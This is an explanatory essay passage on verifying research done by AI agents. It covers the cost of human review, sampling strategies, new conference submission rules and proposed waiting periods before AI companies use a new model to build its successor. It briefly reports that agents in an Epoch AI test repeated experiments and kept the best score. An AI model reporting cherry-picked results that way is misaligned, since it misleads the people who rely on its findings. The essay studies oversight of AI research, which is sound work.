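Both sides suggest testing agents on research that people have already finished but that the model has not seen. Such a test has a definite answer, but it can only reward findings that people could recognise as correct. It also goes out of date quickly, as Epoch AI found when newer models had probably already seen the human method it wanted them to rediscover. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a second test, in which non-experts supervise an agent on a task that experts can easily judge. The experts' grades would then measure how well people can supervise work beyond their expertise, as everyone may have to do with more advanced agents.

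### The cost of human checking

Requiring too much human checking can make the checks superficial. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, and five minutes is seldom enough to check four hours of work. The reviewers would approve every task with little idea of what they were approving.

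Overseers can also make things worse. Clymer points out that they may leak secrets, make mistakes or raise so many false alarms that colleagues ignore them. In the invented example, reviewers never rejected sound work. Suppose instead that they catch half of the flawed papers but also reject 10% of the sound ones. From the agents' 1,000 papers, they would remove 75 flawed papers and 85 sound ones. If the agents improved until only 20 papers in 1,000 were flawed, the same reviewers would remove 10 flawed papers and 98 sound ones.

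A lower error rate can therefore justify less human review when errors do little harm. In the second case, review is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed paper does about ten times as much harm as losing a sound one, even before counting the reviewers' time. That is easily true of a drug trial but probably not of a routine software test.

Delay can also be dangerous. Carlsmith worries that AI could greatly speed up research that makes models more capable while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. Requiring people to approve every step of safety research would then leave less of it finished when more dangerous systems arrived. Companies could reduce this problem by slowing capabilities research, or by using people only where other checks fail.

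### Matching the check to the task

The most efficient check depends on the agent's task. A proof checker can replace weeks of reading, but it can't help decide whether a survey asked the right people.

| Task | Most useful check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement means what the paper states |
| Improving a measured score | A new run by someone else, on data the agent has never seen | Whether the score measures anything useful |
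| Analysing data | Rerunning the code from the raw data, then comparing it with an independently written analysis | Whether the data and method can answer the question |
| Reporting experiments | An audit of the logs against the paper and the original plan | Whether any differences change the conclusion |
| Choosing a question or interpreting results | Several experts who first judge the work separately | Almost everything |

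A new run is an easy way to catch agents that repeat an experiment and keep the best score, as both agents did in Epoch AI's first test. If luck had raised the chosen score by 1.5 points, a new run would score 1.5 points lower on average. Rerunning the original code is even easier, but finding bugs requires the second analysis in the table, preferably written by a person or a different model.

Human reviewers should spend their time on questions that automated checks cannot settle. Suppose reviewers have 2,000 hours for 1,000 papers produced by AI. They could spend two hours on each paper, which is too little to understand most of them. Or they could have software compare every paper with its logs and code, and spend 20 hours on each of 100 papers. They would choose the 50 papers that the most other work depends on and a random sample of 50 from the rest.

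The random sample would show how far to trust the papers that nobody read. If reviewers found serious flaws in eight of the 50, the true rate among the unread papers would probably be between 7% and 29%, or higher if the reviewers missed some. They might then decide not to rely on the unread papers at all. But any particular paper would have only about a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the sample would probably miss a single disastrous error.

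Clymer suggests a more flexible kind of sampling for very large projects, in which a reviewer asks whether the agents considered a particular objection and an AI system points to the relevant part of the logs. This works only if each claim comes with its assumptions and evidence, so that a person can check it without reading everything else. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to read. Developers could test the condensed version by checking whether another agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the original research.

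### Rules at conferences and journals

Conferences and journals have begun to change their rules, mostly to deal with the number of papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without new rules. It also reports that submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR tripled in a year to 60,000. If three members of STOC's 99-person programme committee read each paper, a rise from 800 submissions to 1,600 would increase the average member's load from about 24 papers to 48.

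The committee was also concerned that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. It adopted several rules as experiments:

- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Authors must be human, give their names and take full responsibility for the paper.
- Submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.
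- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use, and reviewers remain responsible for their decisions.
- An author must record a video explaining the work.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author's own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video cannot correct an error or supply a missing proof, because the paper has to stand on its own.

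An author who can explain a proof has probably read it carefully, so the video helps restore the first check that peer review relies on. It is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct, since a person can sincerely and fluently explain a false one. STOC also requires proofs complete enough for readers to verify the main claims, which does more to expose errors if someone checks them.

The submission limit is useful even if it doesn't improve the papers. In the invented example, suppose reviewers can handle only 100 papers, and authors submit a random 100 of the agents' 1,000. If reviewers catch half of the flawed ones, seven or eight get through, compared with 75 when reviewers have to handle all 1,000. But a limit for each author doesn't guarantee such a small total, because the number of authors can still grow.

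The computer vision conference CVPR ties submissions to reviewers more directly. It allows up to 25 papers per author, but for 2027 it added a limit of one paper per author where nobody on the author list is qualified to review for the conference. Qualifying generally requires an accepted paper at a recognised venue. The new limit makes it harder for newcomers to submit many papers without adding anyone who can check them, but it could also hold back a capable newcomer with several good papers.

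Other fields are making similar changes. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) caps submissions and notes that AI has made it easier to review literature, clean data and design statistical models. The FAccT conference, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors may now use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. Reviewers can use the disclosure to decide where to look more closely, but it won't reveal an error that the author missed.

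### A waiting period for new models

AI companies face a different problem, because they can use a new model's research to build the next model before anyone outside the company has seen the new one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

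Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, but opposes stopping AI development altogether. A wait between a new model and its successor would also give people time to find errors in the new model's research before they affected the successor, although that is not the wait's main purpose.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

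Agents can complete many projects in 14 days, but people might struggle to check them in that time. If a new model makes a certain severe error in one project out of 100, testers would need to check about 300 projects to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If each project takes an expert one day to check, and the expert always recognises the error, this would require about 30 experts during a 14-day wait, seven during a 60-day wait or five during a 90-day wait. A company could probably find 30 experts, but finding rarer errors would take many more, and longer projects would leave less time for checking.

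Critics want a longer wait for a different reason. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days by about two weeks if the rule applied throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and would prefer to stop.

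Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. But the six weeks could still help oversight if staff use them to find faults they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A fixed waiting period, by contrast, could end before anyone had finished checking the new model's work, unless the agency used its power to lengthen it.
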